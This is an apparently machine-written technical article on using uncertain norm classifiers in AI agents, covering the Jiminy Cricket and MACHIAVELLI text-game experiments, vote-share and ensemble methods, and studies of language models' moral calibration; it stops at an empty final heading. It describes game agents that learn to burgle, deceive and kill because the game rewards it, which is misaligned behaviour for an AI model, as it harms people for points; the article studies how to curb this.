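# Acting on an uncertain norm classifier: ensembles, error bounds and asking a human

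## What a norm classifier tells an agent, and what a single score leaves out

A norm classifier, or norm model, is a machine-learning model that takes a short description of an action and predicts how people would judge it. It gives each action a norm score from 0 (acceptable) to 1 (wrong). Such a model can be used inside an agent, a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. The goal usually doesn't include morality. If a game awards points for burgling a house, an agent that learns from points will learn to burgle, and the designer can use the norm score to counteract that incentive.

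The score is only a prediction. A score of 0.5 may mean that the model had too few relevant examples in training to predict well, or that people disagree about the action, so there is no single verdict to predict. The agent can't tell which from the score alone. A designer who wants a cautious agent has to represent that doubt and decide how the agent should respond to it, including whether it should stop and ask someone. Much of the evidence on how to do this comes from related work on reward models (which predict what outputs people prefer), robot planning and learning theory, but two experiments with text-game agents, from 2021 and 2025, used norm models directly.

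### Where the scores come from

The builders of a norm model collect short descriptions of actions, ask people to judge them, and train a language model to reproduce the judgments. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, describes a model called Delphi that learned from 1.7 million judgments by crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks for pay), most of them educated white Americans. On descriptions held back from training, Delphi's output matched the crowdworkers' label 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4 with no examples in its prompt.

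Delphi handles a fair amount of the context that makes the task hard. It classifies killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. So a norm model can do much more than flag bad verbs. But its verdict depends entirely on the description, and the child can't affect it unless mentioned there.

A classifier's output also depends on whose judgments it was trained on. Delphi outputs "it is normal" for eating with the left hand in India or Sri Lanka, where people consider this unclean and offensive.

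*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) introduced ETHICS, a smaller collection that matters more for the agent described next. It contains text scenarios on justice, well-being, duties, virtues and commonsense morality. The commonsense part holds about 21,000 scenarios labeled by English-speaking annotators. To keep the cases clear-cut, the paper left out scenarios on which annotators agreed too little. This is sensible for a test, which needs right answers. But a model trained on such data gets no examples of a divided public. Nothing in its training pushes it to give divisive actions a middling score, so a middling score could have almost any cause.

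### The Jiminy Cricket agent

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) attached a norm model to an agent and measured the effect. Its language models are old, but the design is simple enough to see what each part does.

The Jiminy Cricket test bed consists of 25 text adventures from Infocom, a 1980s games company. The player reads a description of a scene and types a command. Over six months, a group of students went through more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and marked every morally relevant event. Each mark carries a degree from 1 to 3, with 1 for trespassing or lying, 2 for theft and 3 for killing a person. An action counts as wrong if something about it is bad, even if the circumstances might outweigh the bad. As a check, two annotators labelled 42 scenarios independently. They agreed on the broad category every time and on the finer label,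 which includes the degree, 95% of the time.

These marks serve as the reference judgment. The researchers add up the degrees of all harm to others in an episode of at most 100 actions and call the sum immorality. They measure progress separately, as the percentage of the remaining game score that the agent obtains. Making progress can conflict with keeping immorality low. In walkthroughs by human experts, 17.2% of the actions that earn reward are immoral.

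The underlying agent, CALM, uses a language model (GPT-2) to propose commands that fit the scene. A second network then gives each command a Q-value, an estimate of the game reward it will lead to. The agent draws a command at random with probability proportional to the exponential of its Q-value, so it chooses high-value commands most often.

The norm model enters between the Q-value and the draw. It is RoBERTa-large, a language model that the team trained further on the commonsense part of ETHICS. For every candidate command the program forms a sentence from "I", the command and a full stop, such as "I take lantern." The norm model turns that sentence into a score f(a). It receives no information about the room, the lantern's owner or anything that happened earlier. The agent then replaces the Q-value with a new one:

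Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − γ · 1[f(a) > τ]

Here c is the context, a the command, and τ the threshold. The term 1[f(a) > τ] equals 1 if the score exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. The constant γ sets the size of the penalty, and Hendrycks and colleagues used γ = 10 throughout. The odds of a command are proportional to the exponential of its value, so subtracting 10 makes it about 22,000 times less likely relative to other commands, which in practice bans it.

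Where to put τ is then the main decision. To make it, the researchers followed the expert walkthroughs, generated 100 commands at each step, and used the game annotations to sort the commands into wrong and acceptable. They chose the threshold that gave a false-alarm rate of 10%. A false alarm is an acceptable action that the norm model flags as wrong, and the false-alarm rate is the share of all acceptable actions that it flags. The threshold came out at 0.39. (This cut-off carries no guarantee for other games or other commands, which is what later methods for setting a threshold with a stated error rate try to add.)

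The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), computed on the same commands, measures how well the model separates wrong commands from acceptable ones, regardless of the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong command gets a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing gives 50% and perfect separation 100%. The norm model reached 72.5%, so in more than a quarter of such pairs it gave the acceptable command the higher score. This result is weak but not very surprising, since the same model answered only 63.4% of the questions correctly on a hard test set of commonsense moral cases.

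### A hard threshold beat the raw score

Hendrycks and colleagues compared several ways of using the norm model. They also ran versions with an oracle, a perfect classifier that takes its labels directly from the game annotations.

| How the agent uses moral judgments | Immorality | Completion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (CALM) | 3.13 | 3.68 |
| Subtracts the raw score, times 10 | 2.42 | 3.08 |
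| Subtracts 10 if the score exceeds 0.39 | 1.90 | 3.64 |
| Subtracts 10 if the oracle finds the action wrong | 0.13 | 3.52 |

With the threshold, immorality fell 39%, from 3.13 to 1.90. (The paper's text gives the reduction as 64%, which contradicts its own table.) Immorality fell in 22 of the 25 games and rose in three, and two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, account for about half of the total reduction.

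With an oracle that judged every action correctly, the agent did almost no harm and got about as far in the games as before. The penalty was the same, so the quality of the judgments had been the limiting factor. In both cases, though, the agent earned under 4% of the available score, and an agent that got further might find that wrongdoing raises its score more often.

The two middle rows compare the threshold rule with a raw-score version, Q′ = Q − γ · f(a), which penalizes every command in proportion to its score. The raw-score version did worse on both measures, with more harm and less progress. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this to noise in the norm model, which could have this effect in two ways. If two harmless commands have equal Q-values and scores of 0.05 and 0.25, the threshold rule penalizes neither, but the raw-score rule subtracts 0.5 and 2.5. That makes the second command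 about seven times less likely, perhaps only because it is oddly worded. Meanwhile, a harmful command with a score of 0.5 loses only 5 instead of 10, so it gets through more often.

This may seem disappointing. If f(a) were the probability that a command is wrong, and γ the harm a wrong command does, then γ · f(a) would be the expected harm. Subtracting expected harm is the standard way to decide under uncertainty, and it uses more information than a yes-or-no flag, so it should do at least as well.

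A norm score can be read as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Among actions with a score of 0.3, for example, about 30% should turn out to be wrong by the reference judgment. AUROC doesn't measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would change the calibration but leave the AUROC at 72.5%.

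The experiment did not measure calibration. The raw-score run also differs from the threshold run in both the size and the shape of the penalty, so a larger γ might have improved the raw-score results. The raw score did worse than the threshold in 18 games, better in five and the same in two, but three detective games (*Deadline*, *Moonmist* and *Suspect*) account for about two thirds of the overall difference.

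Still, the other numbers in the study also suggest that the model is poorly calibrated on these commands. A nearly random agent, choosing among the same kind of generated commands, collected only 2.75 points of immorality per episode, so wrong commands are probably rare. If 3% are wrong, 1,000 commands contain 30 wrong ones and 970 acceptable ones. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the threshold flags 97 acceptable commands and at most 30 wrong ones, so at most 24% of the flagged commands are wrong. If the model were calibrated, at least 39% would be wrong, since every flagged command scored above 0.39. The 3% is an estimate, but the conclusion holds as long as fewer than about 6% of commands are wrong.

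The score is a softmax probability. Softmax is the standard function that converts a network's raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1. These numbers have the form of probabilities whether or not they match any real-world frequency. Someone therefore has to check a softmax output of 0.7 against labelled cases before a designer can use it to measure how unsure the agent should be.

### Steering with classifiers in 2025

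By November 2025, language models had improved and researchers had larger games to work with. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games in which the player picks from a list of options. Annotations mark which options involve deception, killing, stealing and so on. The researchers trained one classifier for each attribute. In ten of the test games, they used the classifiers to steer agents that had already learned to maximise game points.

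Their rule mixes two sets of action probabilities:

π(a) = (1 − α) · P_RL(a) + α · P_attribute(a)

P_RL comes from the trained agent's Q-values. P_attribute comes from the classifiers and is higher for options with less of the unwanted attribute. The weight α runs from 0 (the agent alone) to 1 (the classifiers alone). A designer can change α or the list of attributes without retraining the agent.

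Steering does reduce the targeted behaviour. On a scale where a random player scores 100, the unsteered agent scored 142 for deception. Steering against deception lowered that to 79 at α = 0.5 and 65 at α = 1. For killing, the figures were 162, 101 and 50. Average points also fell, from 29.67 to 15.6 at α = 0.5 and 11.9 at α = 1, which is about what random play earns. The result at α = 1 is unsurprising, because the agent then ignores its game knowledge altogether. The loss of nearly half the points at α = 0.5 is more informative, because the agent still uses some of that knowledge. An agent trained with a thresholded penalty like Jiminy Cricket's kept 27.65 points, but its deception score was higher, at 98.

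The classifiers caught most violations but also raised many false alarms. Their average accuracy was 88.8%, and their average recall, the share of real violations that they caught, was 89.6%. But their average F1 score was only 24.4%. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct, and is low when either is low. For killing, a recall of 94% and an F1 of 20.3% imply a precision of about 11%, so roughly nine flags in ten are false alarms. Mujtaba and colleagues accept this because they consider false alarms less risky in these games than missed violations. That seems fair for a game, but less obviously so for an agent with useful work to do.

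The training data is part of the cause. Killing appears in nearly 100 options and is absent from almost 20,000, and the researchers trained on equal numbers of both so that the classifier would not ignore the rare class. This helps recall but distorts the probabilities. Even if a score of 0.9 were exactly right for the balanced sample, it would mean only about a 4% chance that an option involves killing when options occur at their actual rates.

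The mixing rule also discards how bad the options are overall. To obtain P_attribute, the method applies a softmax across the available options, and a softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If two options have violation probabilities of 0.2% and 5%, both fairly harmless, the rule gives the first about 95% of the weight. It does the same when the probabilities are 95% and 99.8% and both options are almost certainly killings. The agent therefore can't tell from P_attribute that every option is bad, which would be a reason to stop.

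The method doesn't estimate how reliable a given score is, and it has no provision for refusing or asking a human. The training procedure also discards records on which the crowdworkers reached no consensus, as ETHICS did with its low-agreement items. One paper can't represent a whole field, but four years after Jiminy Cricket, this approach to steering still used only the norm model's score.

### Two kinds of doubt and four things to do

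The missing information comes in two kinds. One is model ignorance, which the technical literature calls epistemic uncertainty and which more data or a better model would remove. Delphi's mistake about eating with the left hand is an example, because people in India have a fairly settled view that the model could learn from more Indian judgments.

Human disagreement is the spread in people's judgments of the same case. For example, when a passenger reclines her seat on a full flight, some people find it rude and others think she paid for the recline button. More judgments would let a model predict this split more accurately but wouldn't remove it. Researchers often treat such disagreement as aleatoric uncertainty, which is uncertainty inherent in the thing being predicted. A calibrated score of 0.5 would be correct for the airline seat, but it wouldn't distinguish that case from one the model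 has learned nothing about. Some researchers therefore have the model output a distribution over probabilities (a Dirichlet distribution) instead of a single probability.

Many situations are ambiguous because the description lacks a fact, not because of a gap in the training data or a clash of values. "I take lantern." could describe theft or housekeeping, and people shown only that sentence might disagree because they imagine different owners. Telling them who owns the lantern would resolve most of the disagreement. The Jiminy Cricket agent had this problem with every command, since its norm model never received the scene.

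Suppose an agent in a stranger's house has a middling score for taking the lantern. It can take the lantern, or refuse and leave that part of the task undone. It can also choose another action that serves the same goal, such as looking for a torch outside, or ask a human.

The Jiminy Cricket rule lets an agent act and, to a limited extent, choose a different action, because penalizing one command makes the others more likely. It doesn't let the agent refuse. If every candidate command scores above the threshold, every Q-value drops by 10 and the odds between commands don't change, so the agent acts as it would without a norm model. In MACHIAVELLI, the agent can't refuse because the games require the player to pick an option, and in some scenes every option involves a violation.

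Asking takes a person's time, and how much it helps depends on the source of the doubt. The question about the lantern can be settled by its owner, and someone who grew up in Delhi can correct the verdict on the left hand. But the passenger in the row behind can give only one passenger's opinion of reclining seats.

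## Telling human disagreement from the model's own ignorance

A norm model might give reclining an airline seat a score of 0.5 because people disagree about it, and give the same score to closing the door on a salesperson because the model has almost no relevant examples.

If people do nearly all agree about the door, one person's answer is enough to settle the question, while a hundred answers about the seat would only confirm the 0.5. So an agent that is unsure about the door should look for more evidence, or wait until it has some. For the seat, it needs a rule about how much objection is too much, which more data can't provide.

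To behave this way, the agent needs the predicted share of people who object and an estimate of how far off that prediction is likely to be.

### Learning from vote counts

Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021), in *SCRUPLES*, designed a norm model that estimates both human disagreement and the model's own uncertainty. They used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did, or might do, and ask whether they are in the wrong. Readers vote for one of five verdicts: the poster is wrong, the other party is wrong, everyone is, no one is, or the story leaves out too much to tell. The dataset has 32,766 anecdotes and 626,714 judgments, with a median of eight votes per anecdote. In one anecdote, about a salesperson and a closed door, all seven voters blamed the salesperson.

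Many datasets reduce votes like these to the majority label, so a 5–4 vote looks the same as a 9–0 vote. Lourie and colleagues keep the counts and change the last layer of the network. An ordinary classifier applies a softmax to its raw outputs z to get one probability per verdict. The new layer instead turns each raw output into a positive number, αⱼ = exp(zⱼ), and uses these numbers as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over the ways the public could split.

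Let A be the sum of the parameters. The mean of the distribution, αⱼ/A, is the predicted share of people who give verdict j. It equals what a softmax would have produced, so the new layer loses nothing. The sum A serves as the model's confidence in that prediction. For a predicted share m, the standard deviation is

√(m(1 − m) / (A + 1))

With two verdicts, "wrong" and "acceptable", the parameters (0.5, 0.5) and (50, 50) both give a mean of 0.5 for the share of people who object. But A is 1 for the first pair and 100 for the second, so the standard deviation of that share is about 0.35 and 0.05 respectively. Under (50, 50), the share almost certainly lies between 0.4 and 0.6, as with the airline seat. Under (0.5, 0.5), the most likely shares are those near 0 and near 1. That would fit the example of the salesperson's door, where the model predicts that people will agree but can't predict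 which verdict they will agree on.

Training adjusts the network so that the votes people actually cast become more probable. If N people vote and Yⱼ of them choose verdict j, the standard Dirichlet-multinomial likelihood is

P(Y | α) = [Γ(N + 1) Γ(A) / Γ(N + A)] · ∏ⱼ [Γ(Yⱼ + αⱼ) / (Γ(Yⱼ + 1) Γ(αⱼ))]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial: Γ(n + 1) = n! for whole numbers. (The paper prints Γ(N) and Γ(Yⱼ) instead, which breaks down for any verdict with no votes. Those terms don't contain α, so the slip doesn't change what the network should learn.)

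Suppose ten people vote and all ten object. Under this formula, the parameters (0.5, 0.5) give that outcome a probability of about 18%, and (50, 50) give it about 0.15%. For a five-to-five vote, the probabilities are about 6% and 23%. So the network does best with small parameters (low confidence) when votes are lopsided in a direction it can't predict, and with large parameters (high confidence) when it can predict an even split.

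This only works with several votes per case. With a single vote, the formula reduces to αⱼ/A, and (0.5, 0.5) fits exactly as well as (50, 50). A dataset of any size therefore contains no information about A if it has only one label per action.

### A small gain, and where it came from

Lourie and colleagues score their models by cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave each vote. Lower is better, and a model that gives all five verdicts equal probability scores 1.609. On the test anecdotes, RoBERTa scored 1.046 with an ordinary last layer and majority labels, and 1.030 with the Dirichlet layer.

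Even the best possible predictor would score above zero, because nobody can predict how an individual will vote when people disagree. The researchers inferred the plausible true shares behind each anecdote's votes and estimated that a predictor that knew those shares would score 0.742. By that estimate, the Dirichlet layer closed only about 5% of the gap between RoBERTa and the best possible predictor.

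The models do better on short descriptions, which look more like an agent's candidate actions. In a second task, people read two one-line actions and picked the less ethical one. The Dirichlet layer improved RoBERTa's score on this task from 0.577 to 0.566, where lower is better and the estimated best is 0.498. Much of the difficulty seems to come from long stories with several actors.

The comparison with the ordinary layer mixes two changes, though. The Dirichlet model had a different last layer from the baseline, and it was also trained on every vote instead of the majority label. A further experiment on the development set (held-out anecdotes for tuning the models) separates these changes by including a network with a plain softmax trained to match the vote shares, which the paper calls soft labels. This network and the Dirichlet network both scored 1.027 (lower is better), compared with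 1.043 for majority labels. With BERT, an older language model, soft labels did slightly better than the Dirichlet layer, at 1.053 against 1.059. So the gain may well come from using all the votes, which a designer can do without a new layer.

Cross-entropy also depends only on the predicted shares, so a network whose sum A was meaningless could have scored the same 1.030. A test of A would check whether the predicted shares are less accurate when A is small, or whether A drops on topics left out of training. Lourie and colleagues illustrate the distributions with examples but report no test of this kind. Their experiment shows that a norm model can learn from divided votes, but not that the model separated human disagreement from its own ignorance.

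There is also reason to doubt that A would pass, because the training loss only shapes A on cases in the training data. Nothing lowers A for an action unlike those cases, so the network might output (50, 50) for such an action.

A small A on familiar material can also be misleading, because it may reflect a gap in the description. If the voters know who owns a lantern but the model's description leaves it out, the model should predict a lopsided vote in an unknown direction, and more examples of the same kind won't help. If the voters lack the fact too, the forum's fifth verdict, a request for more information, may be useful. It receives only 2.1% of votes, but if a norm model predicted an unusually high share, the agent would have a good reason to look for the missing fact.

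### Comparing several predictions of the same case

A different approach is to collect several predictions and see how much they differ. They could come from an ensemble, a set of norm models trained separately on the same task. The standard calculation uses entropy, H, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For two verdicts it runs from 0 bits, when one verdict is certain, to 1 bit, when both are equally likely. If pₘ is the prediction of member m, p̄ the average prediction and M the number of members, then

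model ignorance = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

The first term is the total entropy, and the second is the mean entropy of the ensemble's members. The mean estimates human disagreement, since it is high when the individual members predict that people will be split. Subtracting it from the total leaves the entropy that comes from differences between the members.

If two ensemble members both predict that 50% of people object, the total entropy and the mean member entropy are both 1 bit, so the estimated ignorance is 0. If one member predicts 1% and the other 99%, the average prediction is still 50% and the total entropy is still 1 bit. But the mean member entropy is only 0.08 bits, so the estimated ignorance is 0.92 bits.

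This calculation is sound, but its two parts measure human disagreement and model ignorance only if the ensemble's members meet two conditions. The members must each predict what share of people hold each view, so they need training on divided votes. Their predictions must also differ where they lack knowledge. Five models trained on labels from the same American crowdworkers could all predict that nobody in India minds eating with the left hand, and the calculated ignorance would then be close to zero.

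*Disentangling Uncertainty for Safe Social Navigation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Flögel, Gómez Villafañe et al., 2024) describes a simulated robot that acts on such a split while moving among pedestrians. Because the robot's actions are speeds and turns, the split uses variances instead of entropies. The variance of the members' mean actions estimates ignorance, and the average of the members' variances estimates randomness in the surroundings. When the robot was uncertain, it switched from its usual social behaviour to conservative collision avoidance, and it had fewer collisions in disturbed environments. This supports caution under uncertainty, but only in a setting where nobody disagrees about whether a collision is bad. The paper also cites a benchmark on classification tasks, which found that separating the two kinds of uncertainty was still an unsolved problem.

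Training a large language model several times is expensive, so researchers often vary the question instead of the model. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) gave 28 language models 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 high-ambiguity ones, such as whether to help a dying mother end her life. They wrote six versions of each scenario, using three question formats and both orders of the two possible actions, and sampled several answers to each version.

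They then computed the average entropy within a version and a consistency score, which is 1 minus the average divergence of the versions from their mean. In bits, the total entropy equals the average entropy plus the average divergence. This is the same decomposition as for an ensemble, with wordings in place of members.

The split showed that several very small models looked uncertain even in the easy scenarios for two different reasons. Those from OpenAI gave confident answers that changed with the wording, while those from Google and BigScience, an open research project, were unsure under every wording. In the high-ambiguity scenarios most models were uncertain, as one would hope. But GPT-4, two Claude models and a few others still clearly favored one action, choosing it about 80% of the time on average.

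Sensitivity to wording can be a warning sign, but a stable answer is weaker evidence that a verdict is settled, because different rewordings test different things. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen, 2026) reports 129,156 judgments by four models on rewritten versions of everyday dilemmas. Surface changes flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which is largely noise, since the models disagreed with themselves 4–13% of the time anyway. Telling the same story from another point of view flipped 24.3%. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict survived surface changes but flipped with the point of view. An agent that tests its norm model only with light paraphrases would treat all of these dilemmas as settled.

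A model can also repeat the same mistake every time. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) examined factual trivia questions, where an answer is either right or wrong. In two of eight errors by a Claude Sonnet model and four of nine by a DeepSeek model, three further samples all gave the same wrong answer. These numbers are very small and come from trivia rather than moral questions, but a model has at least as much opportunity to learn a shared misconception about morality.

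### Modelling the disagreement alone

If people give yes-or-no verdicts, an accurate prediction of the share who call an action wrong already describes their disagreement. Degrees of wrongness are harder, because an average of "mildly bad" might mean that everyone mildly disapproves, or that half are appalled and half don't care. A model with a single output per action can't represent the difference.

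*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) addresses this problem for reward models. It starts from hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's feedback but isn't part of the model's input, such as who is giving the feedback. Suppose a college-advice chatbot learns from its users' preferences, and most users are well off. The majority would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out, although it matters a great deal to the minority who need it.

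Standard preference learning provably ranks options by the average probability that people prefer each one to the alternatives. Political theorists call this rule the Borda count. It mostly reflects how often people prefer an option and can miss how much they care.

Their method replaces the single value with a distribution of values. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every option. When a person prefers option a to option b, the training loss is

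−log Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the negative log probability that a value drawn for a exceeds one drawn for b. If people's choices about an option are inconsistent, a large σ lets the model fit them without a confident error. A second version assigns a probability to each of several fixed values.

The researchers tested the method on chatbot data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. They measured r², the proportion of the variation in value that the visible input explains. With the mean-and-deviation version, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for harmlessness data alone and 0.53 for the mixture. The lower value for the mixture shows that the model detected a conflict in the combined data.

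The information also helped with decisions. The standard reward model scored a harmful response higher than a safe one on 25% of prompts designed to elicit harm. In the fixed-values version, scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its predicted distribution cut this to 13%. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

This method addresses only one of the two kinds of doubt. Siththaranjan and colleagues state that it doesn't try to model uncertainty from limited data, and that the spread can remain even with infinite data. In practice, the spread probably also reflects some of the model's ignorance. If a weak model fails to pick up a detail that determines people's choices, it treats those choices as inconsistent, just as it would if the detail were hidden. A large σ is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that people disagree.

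*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers further evidence that reward models need more than one output. In two collections of human preferences between chatbot responses, standard reward models predicted about as strong a preference where annotators disagreed as where they agreed, even after training on every annotator's vote. Models that output a distribution identified the divided cases better, with an AUROC 0.16 higher. In about a fifth of the divided cases that the researchers examined by hand, the request was underspecified, much like the ownerless lantern.

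This result probably differs from the one in Scruples, where training on all votes was enough, because the tasks differ. The Scruples network predicts separate vote shares for each anecdote, so it can output 50% wherever people split. A standard reward model has to express every comparison as the difference between two fixed scores, and near-equal scores can mean either that people are indifferent or that they disagree. A norm model that predicts vote shares for each action looks like the safer design for an agent.

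### How well language models predict divided verdicts

All of this assumes that a model can predict how people's judgments split. Direct measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that general-purpose language models do this poorly for moral judgments, at least without further training.

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used 1,618 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum as Scruples, with 51,776 human judgments, or about 32 per dilemma. They rephrased the posts to make it harder for a model to recall the original thread. For each dilemma, they asked a language model for as many verdicts as there were human votes, then compared the model's share of "acceptable" answers with the human share. The two shares differed by 0.25 on average for GPT models and 0.28 for Claude models. A council that drew its answers from all the models did best, at 0.22. Asking a model to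 answer as a person of a given age and gender didn't help.

An error of 0.25 is poor on this set of dilemmas, which Russo and colleagues describe as spread almost evenly across levels of consensus, from an even split to unanimity. A program that always answered 50% would also be off by about 0.25 on such a set. The GPT models instead matched people closely where people agree and missed badly where they don't. On the most divided dilemmas, their average error was 0.34, and the council's was about 0.3. Even the best models tended to settle on one verdict on these dilemmas, usually "acceptable".

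The researchers narrowed the gap by adding to the prompt sets of values sampled from those that human commenters had invoked on similar topics. They report a 64.3% improvement in alignment. But the method needs human reasons for each topic, which a designer may not have.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 language models on Scherrer and colleagues' high-ambiguity scenarios and found that newer models are more decisive than those of 2023. They also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the scenarios, so the models' probabilities can be compared with human choices.

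| Model | Same side as people | Mean error in share | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | 0.41 | 3.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 0.31 | 1.66 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 65% | 0.27 | 2.80 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 45% | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 30% | 0.25 | 0.74 |

The first column shows how often the model and the human majority fell into the same one of three groups: for breaking the rule, against it, or close to even. Cross-entropy penalizes confident errors heavily. If it uses natural logarithms, as is usual, always answering 50% would score 0.69, which is better than any of the 22 models scored.

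People were far more hesitant than the recent models. They split 70–30 or more evenly in 60% of the scenarios, while the GPT and Claude 4.5 models did so in at most 20%. With only about 33 people per version of a scenario, a measured share can easily be off by 0.1, but the models' errors are much larger. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are no longer the newest models, but models had tended to become more confident up to that point. Letting GPT-5.1 reason before answering barely changed its choices.

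*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports the same pattern in self-driving car dilemmas, where language models roughly follow average human preferences but express them almost deterministically, while people's answers are graded.

The small models at the bottom of the table have the probabilities closest to human ones, and Llama 2 was uncertain in about as many scenarios as people were. But its answers fell in the right group only 30% of the time, about what guessing among three groups would give. Sauter and Schirmer conclude that its uncertainty is noise, so a designer who picked a norm model for its human-like amount of doubt could end up with one that is uncertain about the wrong scenarios.

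Both studies sampled a model's own verdicts rather than asking it to estimate how many people would object. A norm model trained on vote shares, or a correction fitted to human votes, could well do better. A uniform correction won't be enough, because the models leaned toward "acceptable" on the Reddit dilemmas, while most leaned toward keeping the rule on the high-ambiguity scenarios.

Test data for checking any such correction must include the cases people disagree on, but many tests remove them. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025), which evaluates how well language models recognize moral values in text, criticizes an earlier comparison for keeping only the less ambiguous cases through a strict majority rule. That comparison had found language models superior to humans.

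## Building an ensemble and acting on its cautious score

Disagreement within an ensemble can reveal gaps in what a norm model has learned, but only if the members can make different mistakes. Identical copies of one model always agree, so a designer repeats the training with something changed. What the designer changes determines the resources needed and the kind of error that disagreement can reveal.

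### Ways to make the members differ

A norm model like Jiminy Cricket's learns in two stages. In pretraining, a language model learns from a large body of general text. In fine-tuning, it learns to score actions by training on a much smaller set of human judgments. A designer can vary either stage, or vary how the program queries the trained model.

| What varies | Extra cost | What disagreement can reveal |
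|---|---|---|
| Random seed in fine-tuning | One fine-tuning run per member | Verdicts that depend on chance in training |
| Adapters on one shared model | Little memory, but still a training run and a scoring pass per member | Much the same as new seeds |
| Subset of the judgments | About the same total training, but weaker members | Verdicts that rest on a few examples |
| Prompt | One more query per wording | Sensitivity to wording |
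| Pretraining run | A full pretraining run per member | Errors that come from one pretraining run |
| Model family | Running or paying for several models | Errors peculiar to one developer's data and methods |

A new seed changes the starting values of the output layer and the order of the examples. The judgments and the pretrained model stay the same, so the members have a lot in common. Splitting the data among the members makes them differ more, but each one learns from less data. If a dataset contains ten judgments about eating with the left hand in India, one member may get most of them and score the action higher than the others do. The designer then knows that the verdict depends on very little evidence.

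Adapters are small sets of extra weights that the designer trains while leaving the original model unchanged. Putting several output layers on one shared model takes even less compute. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on reward models that need less compute, cites a comparison in which adapters gave better protection than extra output layers. It also describes averaging the weights of several reward models into one, which can make the scores more reliable on unfamiliar inputs. But the averaged model gives only one score, so an agent that needs the spread of scores can't get it this way.

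Light paraphrases of a prompt make a poor ensemble, because changing the point of view flipped far more verdicts in van Nuenen's tests than changing the wording did.

If all the members learn from the same judgments, none of these methods will reveal errors in those judgments. A designer could train each member on judgments from a different group of people, but the spread would reflect human disagreement as well as model uncertainty.

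### Three ways to combine the scores

Let fₘ(a) be the score that member m gives to action a, where 1 means wrong, and let M be the number of members. The plain average is

f̄(a) = (1/M) Σₘ fₘ(a)

The worst case is the highest score that any member gives, maxₘ fₘ(a). The third option adds a penalty for disagreement:

f̄(a) + λ · s(a)

Here s(a) is the standard deviation of the members' scores, and λ sets how much disagreement counts. The worst case and the penalized mean are both pessimistic, because they move the result toward "wrong" when the members disagree.

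Suppose five members score two actions that would serve the agent's goal about equally well.

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Members' scores | .10, .15, .20, .15, .80 | .35, .30, .30, .35, .30 |
| Mean | .28 | .32 |
| Standard deviation | .26 | .02 |
| Worst case | .80 | .35 |
| Mean plus one standard deviation | .54 | .34 |

A has the lower mean score, but B has the lower worst-case score and the lower mean plus one standard deviation. With the Jiminy Cricket agent's cut-off of .39, both actions pass under the mean, and the agent takes whichever it expects to earn more points. Under either pessimistic score, only B passes.

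Whether the pessimistic choice is right depends on why the fifth member gave A a score of .80. If A is eating with the left hand in Delhi, and only that member was trained on Indian judgments, then the mean dilutes the one informed score with four uninformed ones. If an odd phrase caused the high score, using the pessimistic scores rules out a harmless action. The agent can't tell from the scores alone which of these happened.

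Changing the rule also changes how many false alarms a given cut-off produces. Hendrycks and colleagues chose a cut-off of .39 because it gave a single model a false-alarm rate of 10%. If each of five members had that rate and their errors were independent, using the worst case would flag 41% of acceptable actions (1 − 0.9⁵). Adding a member can raise the highest score but never lower it, so a designer who uses the worst case has to set a new cut-off for each size of ensemble.

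The penalized mean allows finer control. In the example, B becomes the better choice once λ exceeds about 0.17. A goes over the cut-off at about 0.42, and B at about 2.9, after which the agent can't take either action without a penalty.

To tune λ, a designer needs labelled actions that none of the members trained on. The designer can then compare values of λ by resetting the cut-off for each one, so that the false-alarm rate stays at 10%, and counting the violations that pass. Keeping the cut-off at .39 would make the comparison less fair, because a larger λ raises every score on which the members differ at all. This works partly like lowering the cut-off, which would also have stopped some of the violations. The comparison should include λ = 0, which scores each action by the mean alone. If no positive λ does better, the spread contributes nothing on those cases. Some of the cases should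 come from unfamiliar settings, since the members may agree about everything that resembles their training data.

### Evidence from reward models

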